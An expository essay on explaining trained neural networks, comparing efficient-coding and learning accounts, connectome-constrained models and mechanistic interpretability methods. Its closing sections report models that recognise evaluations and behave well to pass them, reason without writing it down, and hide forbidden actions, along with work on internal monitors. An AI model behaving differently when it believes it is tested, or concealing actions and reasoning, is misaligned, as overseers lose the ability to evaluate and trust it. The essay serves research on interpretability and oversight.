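All three networks were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, especially in their deeper layers. Networks with random weights did not show the pattern, and shuffling the trained weights destroyed it. When Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, sensitivity rose for diagonals and fell for vertical and horizontal lines, but some of the original pattern remained. They traced part of the remaining pattern to architecture. Some networks pool their inputs over overlapping patches of a square grid, which favours vertical and horizontal lines before any learning.

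Colour was a cleaner test, since a square grid shouldn't favour any hue. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that were more common in ImageNet. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted every hue by 90 degrees around the colour wheel and retrained the network, its sensitivity shifted too. They show only one network for each condition, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

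Benjamin and colleagues tested whether networks become more sensitive to common features only because those features are more useful for the task. They trained a small network to report the orientation of stripes, and deleted more of the labels for common orientations until every orientation supplied the same total information. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. Usefulness also mattered, because networks don't learn a feature that carries no information about the labels, however common it is.

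### Why common features come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how this happens in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Take a single feature. Let p be the weight from the feature to the hidden layer and q the weight from there to the output, so that the output responds to the feature with strength a = pq. Training pushes a towards s, the strength of the relationship between the feature and the correct output. Gradient descent changes the weights by

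τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ sets the pace. Each weight's change is proportional to the other weight, so hardly anything happens while both are tiny. If p and q start out equal, the two equations combine into τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), and the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting value. The curve is flat at first, rises steeply and then levels off at s.

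With a₀ = 0.001, a feature of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about 1.04τ, and a feature of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. At 2τ, the stronger feature is more than 99.9 per cent learned and the weaker one about 5 per cent. Stopping training then would leave the weaker feature mostly unlearned, even though the network could represent both.

The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the weights start small, and that the features don't interfere with each other. In simulations, it was still a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warn that how well it fits nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

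In this example the stronger feature also ends up with a higher value, 4 instead of 1, so some of the difference would survive any amount of training. Benjamin and colleagues avoided this by training linear networks to reproduce small patches of photographs. The perfect solution is to copy every feature with a strength of exactly 1. For two layers, the equation becomes

da/dt = 2λa(1 − a)

where λ is larger for features that vary more from one image to the next. If λ is 4 for one feature and 1 for another, they reach half strength at 0.86 and 3.45 units of time. At time 2, the sensitivities (a²) are about 1 and 0.003. By time 10, both are practically 1.

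So in this model the unequal sensitivity is temporary, and the network passes through stages that resemble a child's development. The fineness of the stripes it could detect increased roughly in proportion to its training, much as infants' vision sharpens with age.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Further measurements of adults' sensitivity to common and rare features would not help much to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same correlation. After very long experience, however, the oblique effect should fade if unfinished learning causes it, but last for life if the cause is noise or a limited number of neurons.

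The effect persists in adults, which counts against the simplest learning account. Suppose an infant reaches half its final strength for vertical lines at three months and learns diagonals at a quarter of that speed. In the copying network, diagonals would reach half strength at 12 months and 95 per cent at about 17 months. These ages are invented, but the gap would close early in childhood under most plausible choices.

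Benjamin and colleagues answer that learning about one feature may slow down once the others are good enough for the task, so an adult's learning could stay unfinished indefinitely. That is possible, but it makes the explanation compatible with an oblique effect of almost any duration. A better test would be to give adults long practice at judging diagonals, with feedback, and see whether they eventually judge them as well as vertical lines.

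Changing an adult animal's environment could also separate the explanations. Both predict that an adult moved to a world full of diagonals will get better at diagonals. If its capacity is fixed and fully used, it should also get worse at something else. In the copying network, a feature that disappears from the images has a λ of zero, so its weight stops changing and nothing is lost. The networks trained on rotated photographs can't settle this, because they started from scratch and had no earlier skill to lose. A loss in a real animal would be ambiguous, since unused synapses might weaken for other reasons. Improvement on diagonals without any loss elsewhere would be harder to reconcile with the capacity explanation.

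The explanations also differ over how perception improves. Some researchers had attributed children's improvement to falling internal noise in a code that is efficient at every age. The learning account attributes it to a stronger signal. Benjamin and colleagues cite experiments in which practice strengthened the signal. This is evidence that learning improves perception, but not that unfinished learning explains the oblique effect in adults.

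Both causes could operate together, with learning mattering less as the animal ages. In the thesis, Benjamin points out that evolution must have favoured infants who learn effectively as well as adults who encode the world efficiently. A normative modeller could therefore ask which learning rule works best with limited experience. An adult who learned by that rule need not have the best possible code.

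### Measuring how optimal a system is

Arguments about optimality are often hard to settle because a system can be close to an optimum without reaching it. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, treat optimality as a matter of degree. They start from a normative theory's utility function U, which scores every parameter setting θ, and turn it into a prior, the probability of each setting before anyone looks at the data:

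P(θ) ∝ exp(βU(θ))

When β is zero, every setting is equally probable. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best settings.

A type of cell might have four possible settings, one with a utility of 1 and three with a utility of 0. The good setting has a probability of 25 per cent when β is 0, 71 per cent when β is 2 and 98 per cent when β is 5. If 71 out of 100 recorded cells have the good setting, the best estimate of β is about 2, which measures where the cells fall between random and perfect.

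The same prior can help to identify a single cell's parameters. With β at 2, the good setting starts out 7.4 times as probable as any particular alternative. If each recording is three times as likely under one of the alternatives, two recordings are nine times as likely under it, which is enough to outweigh the prior. In simulations of 100 neurons, each shown 2,000 patches of natural images, a moderate β gave significantly better estimates of the neurons' receptive fields (the patterns of light and dark they respond to) than the data alone. When β was very large, the data had almost no effect on the estimates.

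Młynarski and colleagues then applied the method to real neurons. They used 250 receptive fields from the visual cortex of macaques to test the theory that cells should respond sparsely, staying nearly silent for most images and responding strongly to a few. For comparison, they scored a million random receptive fields. Of the real ones, 204 scored higher than 95 per cent of the random ones, whereas chance would give about 12. On a scale where 0 is the random average and 1 is the maximum, the whole population scored 0.69, but cells differed widely. The best-fitting division into groups had 135 cells at 0.94, 95 at 0.52 and 20 near zero.

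The method can also reject an objective. Cells from rat retinas scored 0.85 for predictive coding, which is signalling the difference between the current light and the light expected from earlier input. The estimate of β was negative for the rival objective of transmitting as much as possible about the current light, so the cells did worse on it than random ones. This partly answers Bowers and Davis's complaint that modellers can always find an objective to suit the data.

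In the worm *C. elegans*, neurons that connect to muscles scored over 90 per cent for being in positions that keep their wiring short. But Młynarski and colleagues had estimated from the same data how steeply the penalty for wiring rises with distance, so the score isn't fully independent evidence that the positions are optimal. They warn that a more flexible utility function makes it easier to claim that a system is optimal.

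The comparison with random settings is also a fairly weak test, because it depends on which settings the modeller counts as possible. A cell that ranks 10th out of 100 misses the top 5 per cent, but if the modeller adds 900 absurd settings, it ranks 10th out of 1,000 and passes. Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of range can affect the result.

### Fixing the wiring and training the rest

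*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) combines a connectome with an assumed task. Its model of the fruit fly's motion pathways has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all taken from electron microscope maps. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a speed of response. The strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, with one unknown scale for each pair of connected types. This leaves 734 unknown parameters, compared with well over a million if the wiring had been unknown too.

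Lappalainen and colleagues used gradient descent to find parameters that let the network estimate the motion in video clips. A second, smaller network estimated motion from the neurons' activity, but it received only one instant of activity at a time, so the fly model had to make the comparisons over time. Training used no recordings of real neurons. The researchers used gradient descent only to find a good solution, not to model how flies develop.

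They trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond more to brightening and others to darkening. The median prediction of the networks was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known, and the single best network was right for 30. The networks also identified the fly's best-known motion detectors, T4 cells for bright edges and T5 cells for dark ones. The networks got one cell type, Tm4, wrong in a test with brief flashes.

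The model needed both the real wiring and training. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, it still predicted whether cells prefer brightening or darkening, but it was poor at predicting which direction of motion each cell prefers. When trained with only a list of which cell types connect to which, it predicted neural activity poorly. Sparse wiring probably helped. In simulated networks that recognised handwritten digits, knowing which connections existed led to a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and true responses when 10 per cent of possible connections were present, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent were.

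The wiring and the task together still allowed more than one mechanism. In some of the 50 networks, a motion detector called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others, it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so networks with the wrong mechanism performed the task almost as well. Measuring T4c's preferred direction was enough to choose the right group, and networks in that group also had the right preferences for two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

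This fits the theoretical work mentioned earlier, in which recording a few neurons can resolve what a wiring diagram leaves undetermined. According to the abstract of a talk in the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), the theory in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* can also identify the neurons most worth recording. Choosing the network with the lowest task error is less reliable. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that T4d cells prefer brightening, as real T4 cells do, in the second-best network but not in the best one.

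It is also difficult to say how much of the performance comes from the fly's particular wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) replaced the wiring in ten trained networks with its mirror image, and the error rose by a median of 1.72. However, the other parameters had been tuned to the real wiring, and after 20,000 further rounds of training the mirrored networks were worse by only 0.24. That is still roughly half of the real networks' advantage over the trivial answer "nothing is moving", which is only about 0.5. The real wiring does seem to suit the task better, but by much less than it appeared to before retraining.

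### What if the task is wrong?

Kording and colleagues object that the inferred parameters depend on the task the modeller assumed, and that changing the task may mean fitting them again. A fly uses its eyes for more than detecting motion. If a synapse works best at a strength of 0.8 for motion and 0.4 for some other task, evolution may have produced a strength of 0.6, but training on motion alone will give 0.8. The compiler Kording and colleagues propose would not need to assume a task.

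In *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, the philosopher Elber-Dorozko makes a more general version of the objection. Someone who had never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and model it as a radiator. Some measurements would fit the model, since both get hot when connected to electricity, but the model would miss that the heat is a side effect of producing light. Elber-Dorozko concludes that training a model on a task will explain how a brain performs it only if part of the brain is dedicated to that task. Chess does not meet this condition because brains did not evolve to play it.

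Motion detection in the fly is a much better candidate than chess, because T4 and T5 cells seem specialised for it. The objection is stronger for the model's other cell types, some of which may mainly serve other purposes. Lappalainen and colleagues accept that motion is only one of the circuit's many computations and suggest training on a wider range of tasks. They could then check which parameters stay the same when the task changes, since those would depend less on the modeller's guess.

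### How many biological details does a theory need?

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* argues that theories based on tasks need biological constraints, but only a few. It distinguishes details that limit which algorithms a brain can use from details that support whatever algorithm it has. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon is essential but doesn't restrict which programs can run, whereas the amount of memory does.

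A task alone doesn't fully determine the network that solves it. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compared 3,400 trained networks and found that harder tasks made their activity more alike but their weights less alike. The two-layer network shows one reason weights can differ. If the product pq has to be 4, weights of 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or 8 and 0.5 all give the same output. If each weight uses energy in proportion to its square, these pairs use 17, 8 and 64.25 units. The solution that uses the least energy has two weights of equal size, so minimizing energy fixes the sizes of the weights, which the task had left open.

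In the earlier example of two neurons representing two variables, forbidding negative firing rates can determine what each neuron responds to, but the neurons could still swap places without affecting the computation. A penalty on long connections removes this freedom by favouring arrangements in which similar neurons are close together. Artificial networks trained with such a penalty develop maps resembling those in the visual cortex.

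If this is right, the responses of single neurons can reveal which algorithm a brain uses, and researchers may be able to ignore a great deal of biology. The paper tentatively lists ion channels, spikes, dendrites and learning rules among the details that usually matter less to the algorithm. The fly model suggests that this won't work everywhere, because it needed wiring measured cell by cell to predict which direction of motion each detector prefers. Which details matter also depends on what the model is for. A doctor predicting a drug's effect on ion channels would need a model that includes them. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* added features such as spikes and separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons to a network, and some of these additions improved its predictions of what happens when experimenters use light to control neurons.

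Leaving out learning rules is the most contentious of these suggestions, because Benjamin and colleagues think that learning has lasting effects on what a network does. The paper discusses a case that both sides can explain. Four points lie at the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label, so no straight line separates the two labels. A third coordinate does separate them, by a gap Δ. A trained network uses this coordinate and needs only two hidden neurons when Δ is large, but it uses four, one for each point, when Δ is small.

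The researchers who devised the task explained the switch as a race between two solutions that a network learns at different speeds. A small gap means a weak relationship between the third coordinate and the label, and Saxe and colleagues' formula shows that networks learn weak relationships slowly. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* shows that the energy the weights require predicts the same switch. To turn a gap of Δ into an output difference of 1, two successive weights p and q must satisfy pqΔ = 1. The least energy such a pair can require is 2/Δ, which is 2 for a gap of 1 and 20 for a gap of 0.1.

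One could try to separate the explanations by removing the penalty on large weights and seeing whether the switch remains. This test might not be decisive, because gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find solutions with small weights even without the penalty.

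## Mapping the mechanisms of trained networks

An engineer can do things to an artificial network that no experimenter can do to a brain. The weights are all in a file. The engineer can record every unit on any input, so no unrecorded unit might be driving the others. The engineer can also switch off any combination of units, restore the network exactly and run the same test again.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare studying a trained network to being a physicist who can see and move every atom. They point out that people still don't understand the networks, even though the observations are exact and the experiments perfectly repeatable.

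The parameters are known, but there are far too many possible interventions to try them all, and someone still has to turn the results into a description that a person can read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work on both problems. They try to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal components and their effects on one another, which amounts to reductionist mapping with the measurements already done.

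### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, but with 113 hours instead of 12. The network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and 112, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The main network was a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

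The network turned out to add by rotation. A clock hand at 9 has turned 270 degrees and a hand at 5 has turned 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network uses several clocks that run at different speeds. On clock k, each step of one hour turns the hand by

w = 2πk/113

The network first converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Its middle layers then combine these to get the angle of the sum:

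cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. On the clock with k = 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps bring the hand almost back to where it started. With only this clock, a small error could therefore lead the network to the wrong answer. The network used five clocks, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

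### Checking the explanation

Finding waves in the network's activity would not have been enough to establish this. Jonas and Kording found rhythms in the microprocessor too, and those were by-products. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the network with the parts their explanation predicted, and measured the loss each time. (A network that guessed at random among the 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.73. The trained network's was 0.00000024.)

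For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using one clock explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change.

The explanation also implies that the output depends on only ten patterns of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each of the five clocks. The loss halved when only those ten patterns were kept. Removing just those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

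Cutting parts out of a network can improve it, and Nanda and colleagues found a likely reason in the network's training. During roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the pairs it was given. From then until about pass 9,400 it gradually built the clocks, but its answers to new pairs stayed poor. It then lost most of what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The finished network presumably still contained remnants of memorisation that made its answers less accurate.

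Judged by its answers alone, the network seemed to make no progress for thousands of passes and then suddenly improved. But Nanda and colleagues could watch the clocks form by measuring how well the network would do if it used only them. This is good evidence that the explanation is useful as well as accurate, though they could not predict when the improvement would come.

### Why this network was easy to explain

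The modular addition network has more than 200,000 weights, but five numbers and some school trigonometry describe most of what it does. In Lillicrap and Kording's terms, it is highly compressible because its task is compressible. Modular addition follows a rule that mathematicians already knew, but there is no formula for facts such as balloons often being red.

The researchers also had the right mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves and makes the clocks easy to see. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that these transforms are specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits to solve much harder tasks.

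The limited number of inputs helped as well. With only 12,769 pairs, the researchers could check their explanation on all of them. A language model can receive about 10^94 different prompts of just twenty tokens, if its vocabulary has 50,000 of them. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Even for modular addition, one explanation doesn't fit every network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. One-layer transformers used only a few frequencies, but simpler networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers (56 for a clock with 113 hours). But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a very different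 kind of network, which gives its answers as images. The solution seems common, but researchers have to check each network for it.

### Features in a language model

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and connection in a network. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on how neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed each other's methods, calls this a sort of connectomics for artificial systems.

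A large language model takes in text and predicts the next token. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its other main layers process the information at each position. These models were difficult to map from the start because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, rather than each standing for one concept as researchers had hoped.

The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses three neurons to explain how a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". With 10,000 neurons, there are nearly 50 million such pairs. But all three neurons would fire both for a cat on a chair and for a cat with some bread, so the code works only if few concepts are active at once.

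Researchers use this sparseness to work out the code. Let h be the list of all the neurons' activities at some point in the text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller kind of network that learns a large set of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, called features, such that

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each f is the strength of a feature and can't be negative. Training minimises

|h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

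The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, so a larger λ means fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A person or another AI system then reads the passages that activate each feature and labels the feature, for example as "Texas".

The labels are guesses, and many have not held up well. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the same model also reported different features. When researchers tried to use features for tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

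### From features to attribution graphs

A list of active features also does not show what activated them. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic extended its work on features in March 2025 to trace the intermediate steps between a prompt and the model's response. The resulting diagrams are called attribution graphs.

To make an attribution graph, Anthropic's researchers first build a replacement model. They replace the layers that process information at each position with substitutes made of features and trained to produce nearly the same output. For the prompt they want to explain, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add a correction for anything the features miss. The replacement's output on that prompt then matches the original's exactly.

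With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

contribution = activity of the first feature × weight between the two

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and is connected with a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin". It contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the "Austin" feature. If the "Austin" feature receives 2 in total, 60 per cent of that comes from "Texas". The researchers calculate all these contributions, discard the weak ones, group similar features and draw the rest as a graph.

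In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model worked out the state first and didn't just recall that Dallas and Austin go together. To test this, they replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

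They also found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum and the other works out that it ends in 5. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. So people can't rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer. Willison also mentions an experiment in which the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, evidence that some of the model's concepts aren't specific to one language.

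Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they thought even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Some of the gaps come from the method itself. It copies the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. The correction terms stand for activity that nobody has explained. If most of an answer comes from these corrections, the graph matches the model's output perfectly but shows very little about how the model produced it.

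### Too many combinations to test

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off units. As with brain lesions, switching off one unit at a time can miss units that back each other up, so researchers may also have to test pairs, triples and larger groups.

A network with n units has 2^n combinations of units to switch off. For n = 30 that is 1,073,741,824 combinations, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 12 days. For n = 60 it would take more than 36 million years.

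Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better search method could avoid this. One of several kinds of circuit they studied is a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are switched off. They proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even if it only has to work for a single input. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case of this problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

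Finding a small circuit is still hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one. A circuit that has to work on every possible input is probably even harder to find, because checking each candidate would require searching for an input on which it fails.

However, Adolfi and colleagues found some useful questions that computers can answer quickly. One is which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. For a million neurons and 200 images, this takes only 200 million comparisons. Another is whether a behaviour persists whichever neurons in a small group are removed. For a group of ten, there are only 1,024 combinations to test, however large the rest of the network is.

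They also proposed looking for a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, but may also contain many useless ones. To find one in a network of a million neurons, we can put the neurons in any order. The full set gives the right output, and we can assume that an empty set doesn't. We test the first 500,000. If they work, we test the first 250,000, and if they don't, the first 750,000. About 20 such tests are enough to find a point where adding a single neuron makes the circuit work.

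Adolfi and colleagues think many automatic methods in use find circuits of this kind. One common method tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if its removal does little harm. This would explain why the resulting circuits can seem right on the examples tested but contain unnecessary parts and fail elsewhere.

The hardness results are about the worst case, so they don't prove that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Nanda and colleagues' network had 512 neurons, which gives about 10^154 combinations, but they didn't need to search these because they recognised the waves. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they say the evidence so far is against it. They also note that when the input is fixed, the search for a circuit can be translated into a well-known logic problem for which good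 software exists. That software may be fast enough in practice for some networks.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect search might return more than one answer. Suppose that a network has to answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. It has four hidden units:

- h₁ is 1 if a or b is 1
- h₂ is 1 if both are 1
- h₃ is 1 if only a is 1
- h₄ is 1 if only b is 1

The network outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is at least 1. The pair h₁ and h₂ can do the task alone, and so can the pair h₃ and h₄. A researcher who starts by removing h₃ and h₄ will find that the network still works, and will report that it checks for "either, but not both". Another who starts by removing h₁ and then h₂ will report that it checks for "only a, or only b". Neither circuit can be made smaller, because removing another unit would break it.

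Researchers have found distinct circuits for the same behaviour of the same language model, depending on how they analysed it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits. The problem differs from degeneracy in brains because the network's parameters are all known, and several descriptions fit them.

The disagreement in the small example is easy to resolve by describing all four units. The two researchers went wrong only because they were looking for the smallest circuit. But no one can describe everything in a language model, so the explanation will depend on what researchers choose to leave out.

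Some researchers look for a circuit first and then try to work out what it computes. Others start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it, which is quicker but can't reveal an algorithm that nobody has thought of. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* adds that researchers usually assume each part of a circuit does only one thing. If a part does two, their description of the circuit may include only the one they were looking for.

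### Interventions that mislead

Experiments that change a network's activity are usually more convincing than observations, but they can still lead researchers to locate a mechanism in the wrong part of the network. The Transmitter calls such cases localization illusions.

Suppose a network answers "yes" if its output is positive, and that

output = 3u₂ + u₃

For normal inputs, only unit 3 affects the output. Its activity is 1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no. Unit 1 has the same activity but no connection to the output. Unit 2 has a strong connection to the output, but its activity is 0 for every normal input.

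An intervention can create a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use. In this network, unit 1 has no effect on anything and unit 2 normally stays at 0. An experimenter studies the pattern in which the two units rise and fall together. The strength of this pattern is the average of their activities, so it is 0.5 when the answer is yes and −0.5 when it is no. The experimenter takes a "yes" input and gives the pattern the strength it has for a "no" input. This lowers both units by 1, so unit 2 goes from 0 to −1, the output becomes −3 + 1 = −2, and the answer switches to "no". The experimenter mistakenly concludes that the network stores its answer in this pattern.

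Intervening on each unit separately can catch this mistake. Changing unit 1 alone would do nothing, and recordings of unit 2 would show that it is always silent. This check is harder when a pattern involves thousands of units.

The Transmitter also notes that people can change a network's output in a specific way by altering weights outside the part that an experiment has identified. Adolfi and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues that raises the same doubt about whether knowing where a model stores something helps an engineer choose where to edit it. A successful edit doesn't prove that the engineer found the part of the model that normally produces the output.

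A simplified description can also be right about familiar inputs and wrong about new ones. Suppose a network's activity on some data set consists of two patterns, p₁ with a variance of 100 and p₂ with a variance of 0.01, and that

output = p₁ + 5p₂

A researcher who wants a simple summary will keep only p₁, which accounts for 99.99 per cent of the variance. On these data, the summary is typically wrong by about 0.5, while the output varies by about 10. But if a new kind of input raises p₂ to 4, the error rises to 20.

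Such failures occur in real networks. Friedman and colleagues called them interpretability illusions, and Adolfi and colleagues connect them to their own result that checking a circuit on known inputs is easier than making sure it works on all inputs. This is a practical reason to test explanations on unusual inputs, especially if someone wants to rely on them for safety, since a dangerous behaviour may appear only on such inputs.

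### Is there an explanation to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the search for mechanisms. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have learned some regularity in the world, and that this regularity must be in its internal structure. Researchers can therefore try to extract an existing explanation instead of inventing one that happens to fit.

They distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. A table of all 12,769 answers would be behaviourally faithful to the modular-addition network, but it has no intermediate steps that correspond to the clocks. The trigonometric account has such steps, and Nanda and colleagues could check each one.

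This helps with the problem of several circuits because it rules out explanations that match only the output. It would not settle every case, though. In the example with four hidden units, each researcher's circuit matches the activity of the units it includes and is wrong only because it leaves out the others.

The argument from good performance is strong for the modular-addition network. It answered nearly 9,000 pairs it had never seen, so it can't have relied on memory alone. But a real regularity may still be too long for a person to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and also that networks sometimes just memorise answers or use a collection of unreliable shortcuts. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is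 true.

Lillicrap and Kording would probably reject the conjecture for networks that contain a lot of knowledge about the world. The results so far don't show whether the conjecture holds for such networks. Researchers have a nearly complete explanation of a network that adds, and partial explanations of how a language model answers some prompts. Nobody has a complete explanation of a language model, which would be much better evidence for the conjecture.

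### Tools instead of complete maps

Partial explanations can still be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring whether its methods helped.

Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour in some existing tests fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team responded by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it less aware of the tests. They only needed to find the activity that went with recognising a test and check that changing it made a difference, which they could do without a full map of the model.

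Anthropic has since developed ways to turn internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* says that features and attribution graphs taught its researchers a great deal, but that trained people still had to interpret the results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the interpretations instead. One copy of a language model turns a list of activities into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the original list from the description alone. The two train together, and the system rewards them when the recovered list is close to the original, which is harder to achieve if the description leaves out something important.

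During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. In tests where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to these descriptions did better than those using other methods.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages readable or faithful descriptions. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which, say, a mention of the weather stood for something else. The team therefore checked its main findings with independent methods. It also found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

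The Jacobian lens is a tool with a narrower purpose. It estimates which concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers by averaging how small changes in activity affect what comes later. Some positions in a text give very noisy estimates, which spoil the average. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported as a preliminary result that sorting the activity into clusters and discarding the least useful clusters made the lens better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

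In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the previous year towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but a complete account had proved difficult.

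Part of the reason is that other ways of monitoring models may be getting less reliable. Developers often check models by reading their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

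Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

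## Explaining trained networks by their training or by the ideal solution

Neuroscientists who study learning have to infer the brain's objective, architecture and learning rule from measurements. The engineers who train an artificial network choose all of these, along with the data, and can keep a complete record. Artificial networks should therefore be the most favorable case for explaining a system by its training.

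The training recipe is short except for the data. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone could describe every training image and its label to another person, who still wouldn't grasp the dataset as a whole. So an engineer can know the entire recipe without knowing which part of it produced a particular behaviour. To find out, researchers can watch the behaviour develop during training, or estimate which training examples it depends on.

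### Watching a behaviour develop

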